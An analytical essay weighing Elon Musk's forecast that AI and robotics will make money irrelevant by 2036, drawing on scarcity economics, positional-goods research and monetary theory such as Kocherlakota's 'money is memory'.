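# An economy without money as a forecast of advanced AI, and how to judge speculative economic forecasts

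## The forecast of an economy without money

An economy without money is one where people get goods without paying and without a personal limit on how much they may claim. Getting rid of cash is not enough, because people could still pay by phone, or have a monthly allowance of credits that makes them decide what to go without.

Some technologists expect artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to bring about such an economy. The best known is Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and of SpaceX, which builds rockets and AI systems. In July 2026 he said that money will not matter in 2036. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed but added that politics has to permit it, as Lichtenberg reported in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026).

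The forecast depends on whether goods are scarce. A good is scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than exists. Bread is scarce even where shops never run out, because people would take more than bakers make if it were free, while ordinary air is not scarce. A good's price is what a buyer gives up to get one unit. Money is whatever sellers generally accept as payment, and it is usually also the unit in which they state their prices. Abundance means output so large that many goods stop being scarce, and strict abundance means that no good is scarce. Full automation is a state in which machines can do every task in production, including making more machines.

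### What Musk said, and when

In May 2024, Musk's forecast was still about jobs. He told the Viva Technology conference in Paris that in a benign scenario probably nobody would have a job, there would be no shortage of goods or services, and everyone would receive a "universal high income", his name for payments large enough to live well on without working. He gave this outcome an 80 per cent chance, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*.

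Elon Musk spoke alongside Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November 2025. He said that if AI and robotics keep improving and "if you go out long enough", money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future". Fox Business' *Musk predicts 'money will stop being relevant in the future'* (2025) reports that he immediately made an exception for electricity and mass, which would still be limited because "the fundamental physics elements will still be constraints".

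The horizon of 10 to 20 years often attached to this forecast comes from Musk's remark about work. In the informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he guessed that "long term" meant 10 to 20 years, then predicted that work would be optional, something people do the way some grow their own vegetables. He gave no date for when money would stop mattering, and Huang asked him for a warning just before it does.

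Musk's model for an economy without money is the Culture series, science-fiction novels by Iain M. Banks. In *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, Rogelberg (2026) describes their setting as a post-scarcity world with superintelligent AI beings and no traditional jobs. Money does not exist there, and Musk recommends the books to anyone who wants a sense of "a probable positive AI future".

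Eleven days after the forum, he told the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath more bluntly that in the long term "money disappears as a concept" (The Singju Post, 2025). A moment later he softened this, saying that money's relevance would decline dramatically and that he was not sure there would be any money. In January 2026, he told listeners of the podcast *Moonshots* not to worry about saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it would not matter. He added that such saving would be irrelevant if any of the things he and his hosts had said was true. He was less sure how people would get their high income, and conceded that he had not "got this all figured out" (The Singju Post, 2026).

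Musk was still predicting an economy without money "at some point" in June 2026, the week SpaceX's stock market listing made him the world's first trillionaire. Rogelberg (2026) quotes him telling Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who hosts *Moonshots*, that machines will make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans".

Musk gave the year 2036 a month later, in an interview with The Economist dated 23 July. Addeh's *Elon Musk Predicts Money Won't Be Relevant in 10 Years* words the forecast as "Money won't matter in 2036". Musk said that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that the most likely outcome after that is an age of abundance "where anyone can have anything they can think of", unless something like a global nuclear war prevents it. He knew the forecast sounded far-fetched, and told the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, "Let's see where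 we stand in 2036" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

Musk's later statements add detail but no new date. On 29 October 2026, a user of X, his social network, wrote that they were not worried about their questionable financial decisions, since most of it would not matter in a few years. Musk replied that saving "for the distant future is pointless" given the coming abundance. NDTV's *Elon Musk With $868 Billion Net Worth Says Saving Money For Future* (2026) reproduces the reply in full. In November, at the annual conference of the investment firm Baron Capital, he said that a person could wish for a castle and a superintelligence would make it "as a side project". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* found no timetable in the remarks.

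### The argument in five premises

Musk has given the argument in pieces, in answer to interviewers. Assembled, it has five premises:

1. Machines will do nearly all work.
2. Their output will exceed what people can consume.
3. Once output exceeds what people can consume, nothing is scarce.
4. Money serves only to obtain scarce goods.
5. All this will hold by 2036.

If the five are true, nobody will have a use for money in 2036.

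Musk bases the premise about work on competition. He said on *Moonshots* that "computer" was once a job title, and that whole buildings of people did calculations at desks. One laptop with a spreadsheet now outperforms several hundred of them, and a firm that calculated even a few of the spreadsheet's cells by hand could not keep up. Similarly, he expects companies that are entirely AI to beat companies that still employ people. He expects AI to take over office work first, because it only involves handling information, and physical work to follow once there are enough humanoid robots. The end point he described to Kamath is full automation, in which robots mine the raw materials for chips, solar panels and more robots. Musk thinks production will then "decouple from the monetary system".

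The Economist interview centres on the premise about consumption. Musk said that people want money for housing, transport and entertainment, and asked what they would need it for if machines supplied "more goods and services than any human could possibly consume". NDTV Profit reports the exchange in *Money Won't Matter In 2036, Elon Musk Makes Bold Claim; Explains Why*. Economists use the term satiation for the point at which a person wants no more of a good, even if it is free. Musk's example is that people can only eat so much food. He told Kamath that past that point, AI and robots will run out of ways to make humans happy and will work for other AI and robots.

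He does not argue separately for the premise about scarcity. In the interview he goes directly from the quantity of goods to asking what anyone would need money for, and the listener has to supply the step between them.

Musk has described money in two ways. He told The Economist that it is a means of getting goods and services. He told Kamath that it is "an information system for labor allocation", meaning that paying people is a way of directing what they do. On this view, a trillion dollars is useless on a desert island because there is nobody there to direct. If money only allocates labour, it loses its purpose once machines do all the work, so Musk can reach his conclusion from full automation alone. If money is for obtaining goods, he also needs his premises about scarcity and about people having more than they can consume.

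The date is separate from the other claims. Musk didn't give one at the forum in 2025, and someone could accept everything else on the list but expect it to take a century.

### Three versions of the forecast

Musk's listeners, and often Musk himself, run three different futures together.

In the mildest version of the forecast, nobody needs to earn a living. People still pay for things, but with income that does not come from work. A large share of the quotations support only this version. Musk described it in Paris in 2024, and the comparison with home-grown vegetables is also about it. When the investor Ray Dalio announced a donation to new savings accounts for American children in December 2025, Musk replied that there would be no poverty and "so no need to save money". Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026) quotes an April 2026 post in which he wrote that a universal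 high income through federal cheques was the best way to deal with unemployment from AI. The remarks on retirement and on saving for the distant future also fit this version, since people with a guaranteed high income have little reason to save but still need money to buy things.

Musk's prediction of deflation, a general fall in prices, assumes that goods and services still have prices. He treats the price level as the ratio of money to goods and services, so he expects prices to fall whenever output grows faster than the money supply.

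In another possible future, most goods are free but people still buy some. Musk comes closest to this when he talks about energy. At the forum he named electricity and mass as exceptions to the general abundance. He told Kamath that power generation would probably be "the de facto currency", and he said on *Moonshots* that the currency of the future would be "wattage", though he also said there that AI and robots would make everything "free, basically". Diamandis explained the reasoning in the same conversation: when machines do the work, the cost of a thing falls to the cost of its materials and electricity. He called this "demonetizing everything". Each person could still claim only a limited amount in such a world, and anyone who wanted something that takes a lot of power would need the watts to spend on it.

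The most radical future has no money or prices, as in the Culture. Musk's lines "Money disappears as a concept" and "if you can think of it, you can have it", both from the Kamath interview, fit this version. The castle does too, although in the same appearance Musk promised a "universal extremely high income", which belongs to the mildest version. His statement at the forum that "currency becomes irrelevant" sounds equally radical, but he qualifies it with physical constraints in the first half of the sentence.

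The Economist interview, the only one of these statements to tie the end of money to 2036, contains both extremes. The question of what anyone would need money for suggests a world without it. Yet when Minton Beddoes asked how people would live without jobs, Musk answered that the Treasury should send them cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation, and he replied, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, that with a dramatic increase in output "you can create money in the database". The Economist's own write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, sets his willingness to pay "trillions in tax" beside his view that money will be irrelevant in a decade. Cheques and taxes require money, so "won't matter" may mean only that people will have plenty of it.

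The three futures also require different amounts of the argument to be true. For nobody to need a job, machines have to do the work and people need some claim on what the machines make. For most goods to be free, the output of those goods has to exceed what people want. Only the future without money or prices, if reached by Musk's route, requires strict abundance.

### Why the forecast needs a growth rate

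Producing "more than any human could possibly consume" by 2036 would require output to grow at a particular rate, so the argument about money also involves forecasts of economic growth.

Economists usually measure output by real GDP, which is gross domestic product adjusted for changes in prices. Its growth is the average growth of all goods, weighted by their share of spending. Growth compounds, so at 3 per cent a year, roughly the usual rate for the world, output is about a third larger after ten years. At 10 per cent it is 2.6 times as large, and at 100 per cent, or doubling every year, it is 1,024 times as large.

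Full automation could raise the growth rate by removing the limit that the supply of workers places on output. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the usual sources of output: labour, capital (machines, buildings and so on), and total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of both. The number of workers can't be increased as quickly as the number of machines, so labour limits growth until machines can do everything workers do and also build more machines. The paper cites the economist Robin Hanson for the view that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but then largely sets that case aside to study narrower systems.

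On 24 December 2025, Musk predicted double-digit growth "within 12 to 18 months", or by June 2027 at the latest, which ForkLog (2025) reports as a forecast for the United States. He added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth, as he thinks it should be. Two weeks later, on *Moonshots*, he spoke of "high double digit" growth in output and warned about how economists measure it.

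At a G20 innovation summit in September 2026, Musk gave his forecast in dollars. He said AI would add 20 to 30 per cent to the world economy, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion of production, and humanoid robots might make the gain ten times larger, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* (2026). The percentages and dollar amounts agree if world output is about $100 trillion a year, so this looks like a forecast of how large the economy will become, not how fast it will grow each year. The larger gain would bring output to three to four times its present size. He also expected more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each at least five times as productive as a person, which together would do the work of at least five billion people.

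OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* compares annual growth rates forecast by others in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a post to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, and doubles again. Musk endorsed the post, which OODA Loop interprets as forecasting growth of 100 per cent a year. Ten years at Amodei's rates would multiply output by between 2.6 and 4, and ten yearly doublings by about a thousand. Musk has not said how large a multiple would be more than people can consume.

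## Whether abundance would end scarcity

Some goods would stay scarce however large total output became, contrary to Musk's premise that nothing is scarce once output is large enough. An economy could make ten times as much food, clothing and furniture as anyone can use and still have only one house on a particular headland. Musk told The Economist that people will be able to have anything they can think of, but that can't be true for two people who each want that house for themselves.

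### The zero-price test

A good can be free without rationing only if the amount available in a year, S, is at least as large as the amount people would take at a price of zero, D(0). Strict abundance requires this to be true of every good at once.

Cheap goods can fail this test. Suppose machines make nine billion units of something each year and people would take ten billion if it were free. The price might settle at a fraction of a cent, but there still aren't enough units to meet the last billion wants, so a price, a queue or a quota has to determine who goes without. Free goods can fail the test too. If a museum's free tickets are gone by ten in the morning, the tickets are scarce and the museum is rationing them by queue.

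Digital copies of out-of-copyright books pass this test. Downloading *Middlemarch* leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and even someone who read a book a day for sixty years would read only about 22,000. A charity or library can afford to pay for the servers without limiting what readers take. First editions of the same novel fail the test because the number of copies is fixed, even though the words are identical.

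Computing power has remained scarce so far, despite enormous growth in supply. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch. Patel said the number of transistors in the world had grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell offered a gloomy version of Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. But Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better AI models make an hour of computing worth more.

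Making one good free can also make another scarcer, as with Musk's castle. If a superintelligence builds castles with little effort, far more people will want hilltops to put them on.

### Land and location

A seafront house fails the test because far more people would take one for free than any attractive coast has room for, and some would take several.

Full automation would still change housing a lot. Robots could build houses for little more than the cost of materials and energy, and could reclaim land from the sea. Fast, cheap transport would make remote coasts easier to reach. A short commute is one of the main reasons people now pay so much to live near city centres. Without jobs they wouldn't need to commute, so some of the most expensive land might become less desirable.

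None of this adds a plot to a particular bay or lets more families live beside the same park. Building more densely helps up to a point, but a quiet beach with a tower of flats on it is no longer quiet. Water can also be scarce locally. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*, cite a projection that data centres in Texas, where water is already short, may need about eight times as much water in 2030 as in 2025, or up to 399 billion gallons a year.

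Land is a bigger problem for the forecast than yachts or diamonds, because everybody has to live somewhere and most people care where.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that no amount of growth can satisfy some wants. He distinguished the material economy, where output can keep rising, from a positional economy of things like top jobs, prestigious degrees and unspoilt countryside. He compared competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody gets a better view. Hirsch also counted goods that crowding spoils, such as a quiet beach, as positional. Here the term has a narrower meaning and covers only goods that people value because others have less of them or cannot have them.

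He expected growth to make competition for such goods worse. As people become richer, they have more to spend on the best addresses, whose supply doesn't grow, so they bid up the price.

Full automation would end part of this competition. Many people want a prestigious degree because it leads to a well-paid job, and that reason would disappear if nobody needed a job. Competition to rank above others for its own sake would remain. In Robert Frank's 1985 model of status, the value of a positional good depends on its owner's percentile rank, and only one person in a hundred can be in the top hundredth, however much the economy produces.

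*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports four experiments on how much more people will pay for something simply because others can't have it. The simplest involved 118 people who had each earned $15 for an unrelated task and could spend it on a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid more than that price bought a shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some could not.

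Another experiment offered 100 people online a print of a painting by one of the two economists. Each person named one price for if everybody could buy the print and another for if only a random 60 of the 100 could. The median price was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second. Fifty-three per cent offered more when others would be shut out, and 22 per cent offered less.

The sums are small and the experimenters supplied the money, so the results can't show what share of a rich society's spending would go to exclusivity. They do show a want that more output cannot meet. Some buyers paid extra for a print because other people couldn't have one, and making enough for everyone would remove that reason to pay.

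### Human attention and human-made things

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas argued that spending will move towards what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods as well as art.

Imas starts with the history of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Americans eat more than they did, but machines made food cheap and people can eat only so much, so spending and jobs moved to manufacturing and then to services. People want different things as they get richer, and Imas relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of the movement between sectors to rising incomes rather than to falling prices.

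Imas then asks what people would want more of if AI made every standard product cheap. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much in total as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He thinks demand for the human element will keep growing because it comes partly from wanting what others lack, a desire that is hard to satisfy. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

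Imas connects exclusivity with human work through an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. Telling people that a print was the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent and of AI-made art by 21 per cent. Imas concludes that people regard anything AI makes as reproducible, however many copies they are told exist. He made a stronger claim to Patel, that for AI art it made no difference whether there was one copy or 500. That doesn't fit the 21 per cent in his essay, but in both accounts exclusivity adds more value to human-made art.

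Other experiments keep the work the same and change only who people believe made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many of these, in which people rated the same paintings lower for beauty, profundity and worth when the paintings carried an AI label. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found much the same for songs in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human.

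People's statements about what they would pay are weak evidence, and one experiment suggests that they may not mean them. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Half were told that AI had written it, and the rest were led to believe it was by the novelist Jason Brown. The readers then chose how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Those who were told about the AI rated the story lower, particularly for authenticity, but they offered almost the same amount of money (the difference was 0.2 cents) and almost as much typing. This was true even of the readers, about 36 per cent, who said they valued human writing more.

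The two sets of results may be compatible. A story on a screen is a copy that people read in private, while a print on the wall is an object with a history that its owner can show to visitors. If this explains the difference, the premium for human work will be small for anything people consume as a file and larger for unique objects and in-person services. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Cowen (2026) says he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out, while writing less, because he expects presence and charisma to be what people can still compete on.

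Human attention would still be limited under full automation, because an hour of one person's undivided attention takes an hour of that person's time. Across a whole population, people can't receive more of it than they give, and a popular singer or a trusted doctor couldn't see everyone who wanted to come. Automation would increase the supply, since people without jobs would have more hours to give. Machines could also imitate human attention well, and many people might be content with an AI tutor or therapist.

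### Goods not yet invented

Trammell agrees that some goods need a human, and calls them "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* He disagrees with Imas about whether these goods will take a large share of spending, and their disagreement depends on goods that nobody has thought of yet.

On Patel's podcast he illustrated the point with an imaginary economist in Mongolia in 1400 who tries to predict what people will buy once machines do most of the work. The economist knows about horses, yogurt, yurts and singers. People can only use so many horses and eat so much yogurt, so he predicts that his descendants will spend nearly all their money on singers. His descendants became far richer, as he expected, but they spend almost nothing on singers because inventors kept creating other things to buy.

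In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell applied this to the evidence from household budgets. At any given time the rich spend more than the poor on human services, and he thinks this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. Yet people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, and the share they spend on human performers is still close to zero. What billionaires buy now shows how people spend more money on the goods that already exist, but not how they will spend it when new goods appear. The budget of a very rich medieval Englishman would similarly be a poor guide to that of an American on $40,000.

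Imas accepts the logic, and told Patel that if machines create new kinds of goods fast enough, and the human sector has nothing comparable, labour's share of income goes to zero. But he thinks performers are the wrong example. A doctor does paperwork that a machine could do and also gives patients bad news. If patients will pay more for a human to do that second part, the job survives. He counts nearly 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality and similar work. He also argues that factory goods displaced craftsmen because most households could afford only the cheaper shirt or chair, and that their descendants may be able to afford more.

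Trammell's argument is the better one against any confident forecast of what people will buy, but the example of singers makes it look stronger than it is. Recordings let one singer serve millions, and nursing has no equivalent yet. Nobody knows how much of those 50 million people's pay depends on their being human and how much on the lack of a machine that can do the job. Imas acknowledges this. He says economists would need to ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without the human, and that hardly anyone has collected such data.

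Musk's forecast faces a problem whether Imas or Trammell is right. If people become satiated with machine-made goods, as Imas thinks possible, they will turn to human attention and exclusivity, which are scarce. If Trammell is right, they will keep paying for new machine-made goods, and people don't pay for things that exist in greater quantity than anyone wants. "More than people can consume" only has a meaning for a given list of goods, and the machines meant to produce the abundance would add new goods to that list.

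Full automation could shorten the time each new good stays scarce. If a new drug added ten healthy years to life, nearly everyone would want it immediately, and robot factories might meet that demand within months. Demand for inventions that need a lot of electricity or computing power would be harder to meet, because each invention would compete for that supply with every earlier use.

### The case for abundance

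A defender of abundance can fairly reply that economists exaggerate how much people want. Demand for food, clothing and old books is limited, and John Maynard Keynes thought in 1930 that needs which don't depend on comparison with others might soon be met. Many people with money to spare already live modestly. If most material goods were free, they might take only a little more than they buy today.

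Everyone would have to be satiated, though, including the people with the largest projects. Patel's example was Musk himself, who talks about building mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers) on the Moon. Trammell added that people who always want more machines will save more than people who don't, so in the long run they will hold most of the wealth. At a price of zero, a few such people could use up everything the robots make. A cap on what each person may take could stop them, but an economy without money is supposed to work without personal limits on claims.

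The wish for status may be easier to satisfy than Hirsch thought, because people don't all have to compete in a single ranking. One person can be the best chess player in the village and another can have the finest garden, and online games can create as many leagues as there are players. Some people don't care about excluding others at all, as the 22 per cent who offered less for the exclusive print suggest. But the other contestants have to want the prize, and separate rankings can't satisfy someone who wants what the whole town wants. In a further experiment, Imas and Madarász told some participants that the people who might be excluded wanted the print at least as much as they did, and told other participants that those people wanted it less. The prospect of more people being excluded raised bids in the first group but had no significant effect in the second.

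Virtual places could make desirable locations less scarce. A convincing simulation of a house by the sea is much like the digital book, because one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else except some computing power. It might satisfy people who mainly want the view, which would reduce demand for real coastal homes. Some demand would remain, because other people want the actual place or want to live near particular people there.

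The defender's best reply is that the goods that would stay scarce matter little to most lives. If food, medicine, transport, a comfortable home and endless entertainment were free, a person could ignore first editions and seafront houses and live better than almost anyone does today. That would be an extraordinary improvement even with some luxuries still scarce, but the reply is about how well people would live and does not defend Musk's claim about money.

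### Which version survives

The mildest version of the forecast, in which nobody needs to earn a living, could come true even if land, status and human attention remain scarce. People could receive a high income without working and use it to bid for these things.

The version in which most goods are free but people still buy some is also plausible, but only for goods whose supply can exceed what people would take. Files and basic food are good candidates, as are homes for people who don't mind where they live. Even so, money might feel as important as ever, because people would spend all of it on things that were still scarce, and it would determine who lives where and who gets an hour with the best doctor.

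Musk's argument does not support the radical version, with no money or prices. To support it, the argument would need strict abundance, and full automation can't supply more plots on the same bay or more places at the top of a ranking. Someone could still defend the radical version by accepting that some goods will always be scarce and showing that people could share them out without money.

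## What money does and what could replace it

People could share out scarce goods without money only if something else did what money does now. Musk's premise that money serves only to obtain scarce goods is nearly right, since few people want banknotes for their own sake. But people also obtain scarce goods without paying, as when friends lend each other tools or parents feed their children. The harder questions are why strangers need money and whether they would still need it under full automation.

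### The functions of money

Textbooks usually give money three functions. It is a medium of exchange, so a baker who wants shoes can sell bread to anyone and pay the shoemaker with the proceeds. It is a unit of account because people state prices and debts in it. It is also a store of value, so people can earn it now and spend it later.

Abundance would end the need for a medium of exchange only for goods that became free. Good records could end that need for some scarce goods too. A public library, for example, lends scarce books and records who has borrowed them instead of charging for them.

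The unit of account would be harder to do without. Someone with a fixed supply of electricity who is choosing between a heated pool and a week of computing needs a common measure for the two. Records of what people have given and taken would also need a unit. The unit may be older than coins. Quiggin (2012), in *The unmourned death of the double coincidence*, accepts the anthropologist David Graeber's argument that money began as a way of specifying debts, not as a replacement for barter.

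Nobody would need a store of value if everything they might want later were free. Musk made roughly this argument about retirement. If some goods stayed scarce, people would still save for those, but they wouldn't need banknotes, since most savings are already numbers in a bank's computer.

In *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, the economist Narayana Kocherlakota (1998) objected that these functions describe money without explaining why anyone needs it. He pointed out that societies have other ways to store wealth, other goods could serve as the unit of account, and money doesn't make it cheaper to move goods from one person to another. He explained money as a record of what people have done for others.

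### Money as memory

*Evil is the root of all money* (Andolfatto, 2012) describes a three-person economy in which Adam, Betty and Charlie each own a machine that makes bread at one time of day but want bread at another. Adam wants the morning bread that Betty makes, Betty wants the afternoon bread that Charlie makes, and Charlie wants the evening bread that Adam makes. They meet in pairs, and no pair can barter because only one of the two has something the other wants.

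If all three kept their promises, they would need no money. Betty would give Adam his bread in the morning, knowing that Charlie would feed her later. But suppose they don't trust each other, and a loaf is worth 1 to its maker and 5 to the person who wants it. Betty would then rather keep her loaf than give it away for nothing.

A worthless token solves the problem, as long as the days have no known end. Adam starts with the token and uses it to pay Betty, who pays Charlie, who pays Adam. Betty gives up a loaf worth 1 because she will be able to trade the token for a loaf worth 5.

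A list of past gifts that everyone can see could replace the token. Anyone can use it to work out each person's balance, which rises by one when they give a loaf and falls by one when they receive one. Adam starts with a balance of 1, and the rule is to give bread only to someone whose balance is 1.

| Time | Who gives bread | Who holds the token | Balances (Adam, Betty, Charlie) |
|---|---|---|---|
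| Start of day | nobody | Adam | 1, 0, 0 |
| Morning | Betty, to Adam | Betty | 0, 1, 0 |
| Afternoon | Charlie, to Betty | Charlie | 0, 0, 1 |
| Evening | Adam, to Charlie | Adam | 1, 0, 0 |

The person with a balance of 1 is always the one who would have held the token. If Betty refuses to give Adam his loaf, her balance stays at 0 and Charlie gives her nothing in the afternoon, just as if she had no token. She therefore has the same reason to give with balances as with a token, and nobody has to force her.

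*Money is memory* (Kocherlakota, 1996) proves this for a large class of economies in which people cannot bind themselves to keep promises. It defines money as an object in fixed supply that nobody consumes or uses in production, and memory as each person's knowledge of the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. With memory, people can achieve any distribution of goods that they can achieve with money. The proof follows the bread example. It replaces money with the history of all transactions, calculates an imaginary balance for each person, and has people give goods whenever they would have sold them.

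The reverse is not always true, because a full record can sometimes do better than money. In *Money Is Memory*, Dentler (2026) works through a case with three types of trader who meet at random. Making a good lowers a trader's benefit by 0.2, and receiving the right one raises it by 1. Half the traders have a token and nobody can hold two, so a sale requires a buyer with a token and a seller without one, which happens in only a quarter of the meetings where one person wants what the other makes. With a full record, all of those meetings can lead to a trade, because traders can follow a simpler rule: they produce for anyone who wants their good, and nobody ever produces again for a trader who refuses. If traders value each period's benefits at 70 per cent of those of the period before, a trader can expect a lifetime benefit of 0.89 with the record. With tokens, it is 0.41 for those who start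 with one and 0.03 for those who don't. Dentler acknowledges that the one-token limit makes money look worse than it is.

### What the record leaves out

Records can fail where money works if they list what people did but not what they had the chance to do. *Money versus Memory II* (Araujo and Camargo, 2009) shows this in an economy where people live for two periods. The young can produce for the old, hoping the next generation will do the same for them, but in some pairings the young person can't make what the old one wants.

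If the record includes only what each person produced, a young person who had no chance to help has the same entry, zero, as one who refused. If the next generation punishes everyone with a zero, it punishes some people who did nothing wrong, but if it punishes nobody, the young have no reason to produce.

Money avoids this problem because old people have no further use for their tokens, so they lose nothing by giving them even to a young partner who has nothing they want. They withhold the token only from a partner who could produce and won't. A person who reaches old age with a token has therefore never refused to produce, whether or not they ever produced anything. A record that included opportunities to produce would work equally well, but logging a delivery is much easier than establishing whether somebody could have made one.

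Even a complete record can do harm by preventing trade. *Is Money Essential?* (Jiang, Norman and colleagues, 2023) describes an example with three people and two meetings. In the first meeting, a buyer offers a token to a seller in exchange for a good. That seller can offer the token to a second seller in the next meeting, but the second seller can't spend it. If sellers don't know which meeting they are in, each expects an even chance of being able to spend the token. They will accept it if the good they hope to buy is worth more than twice what it costs them to produce the good they sell. If everything is public, the second seller knows that the token is worthless and refuses it. The first seller expects this and refuses too, so nobody trades.

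Kocherlakota mentions the more familiar problem that an insurer who sees all of a customer's medical purchases might infer a genetic risk of heart disease and refuse coverage. The amount of cash in the customer's wallet doesn't reveal that risk.

These exceptions matter to anyone designing a payment system. Still, good enough records could replace tokens for most purposes, with some loss of privacy.

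### The token and the limit

Removing the token still leaves a limit on what people can have. In the bread economy with a shared list, Betty can't get her afternoon loaf unless her balance is 1. Her balance is a budget constraint, a limit on the total a person may claim, whether in dollars, credits or points. The library has one too if each card allows ten books at a time. Musk's radical forecast requires removing personal limits as well, which goes beyond Kocherlakota's result about economies without tokens.

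Dentler's simpler rule lets everyone who has behaved well ask for goods without any balance. It seems to avoid the problem because a trader in that model can use only one unit at each meeting. If traders could ask for a thousand loaves, the rule would need a limit on either what people want or what they can request.

An experiment in *Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) suggests that the limit matters more than the token. American students played in anonymous groups of eight. In each round, half of them could help a randomly chosen partner. If they did, the helper lost 6 points and the partner gained 16. Some groups had four worthless tokens to trade. Others had a computer record that added one to a player's balance for giving help and subtracted one for receiving it. Partners could see only whether a balance was above zero.

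By the fifth and last game, players helped 72 per cent of the time with tokens, 60 per cent with the record and 47 per cent with neither. Among students who had taken part in an earlier session, the figures were 95, 55 and 29 per cent.

The record did worse because balances could go below zero. Selfish players ran up debts, and others kept helping them. With tokens, a player who had spent their last one had nothing to offer and usually got no help. When the experimenters let players create new tokens whenever they ran out, cooperation fell below the level in the groups with the record.

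This doesn't refute Kocherlakota's theorem, which is about what people could achieve with records, not what they will do. The players could have refused to help anyone without a positive balance, but they mostly didn't. The experiment didn't test a record in which the computer blocked overdrafts. Such a record might have worked as well as tokens, though it would be a bank account.

### Musk's database

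Musk's description of money as a "database for labor allocation" is close to Kocherlakota's. Musk told Kamath that what people call wealth is only numbers in such a database (transcript in The Singju Post).

Full automation would make much of that database unnecessary. In the bread economy, people need tokens or records because each person needs a reason to produce for the others. Robots work without one, so if they did all the work, nobody would have to pay a stranger to bake. Musk is right that a large part of what money does today would then end.

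But the same database also determines who gets things that take no labour to make. When someone buys a plot of building land, the payment settles which of several people will have it, but doesn't cause anyone to make the plot. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, asks what would decide who gets the larger home in the better location if Musk's forecast came true and there were no money. Machine time would also need allocating if two people wanted the same robots in the same week. Musk's castaway with a trillion dollars has nobody to hire and nobody to buy land or water from, so the example can't show that only labour matters.

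Musk thinks energy would still serve as a currency, because no government can create it by passing a law (PolitiQuote's *Energy is the true currency* links to the recording). Kamath objected that solar-powered satellites might make energy free and abundant too, in which case it couldn't store wealth. Musk replied that nobody can really store wealth.

Kamath's objection is a good one. If energy is so plentiful that everyone can take as much as they like, it can't serve as a currency, because nobody would give up anything to get it. If energy is scarce, an allowance of kilowatt-hours is a budget constraint, and the kilowatt-hours would become money if sellers generally accepted them. People would then bid them for things whose value has little to do with energy. A house by the sea would cost more kilowatt-hours than the same house inland, even if it took no more electricity to build.

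### Universal high income

Musk forecasts both a universal high income and an end to money. Because that income would be paid in money, both forecasts can hold only if the income comes first and money ends later.

Musk tends to merge the stages. ABP Live's *Universal High Income, Free Goods* reports that on *Moonshots* he described universal high income as "you can have whatever you want, income". But any income limits how much a person can buy. If people could have whatever they wanted, the government would have no reason to send cheques.

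Larger cheques would not bring about the second stage, which would begin only when goods themselves became free, and some goods will never be free. After Musk's April 2026 post about federal cheques, a user of X asked who would get the penthouse if everybody had a billion dollars. Musk answered that everyone could have a penthouse, because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy", according to NDTV. Robots could build many top-floor flats, but if a thousand people with equal cheques want the same flat, larger cheques only raise the winning bid.

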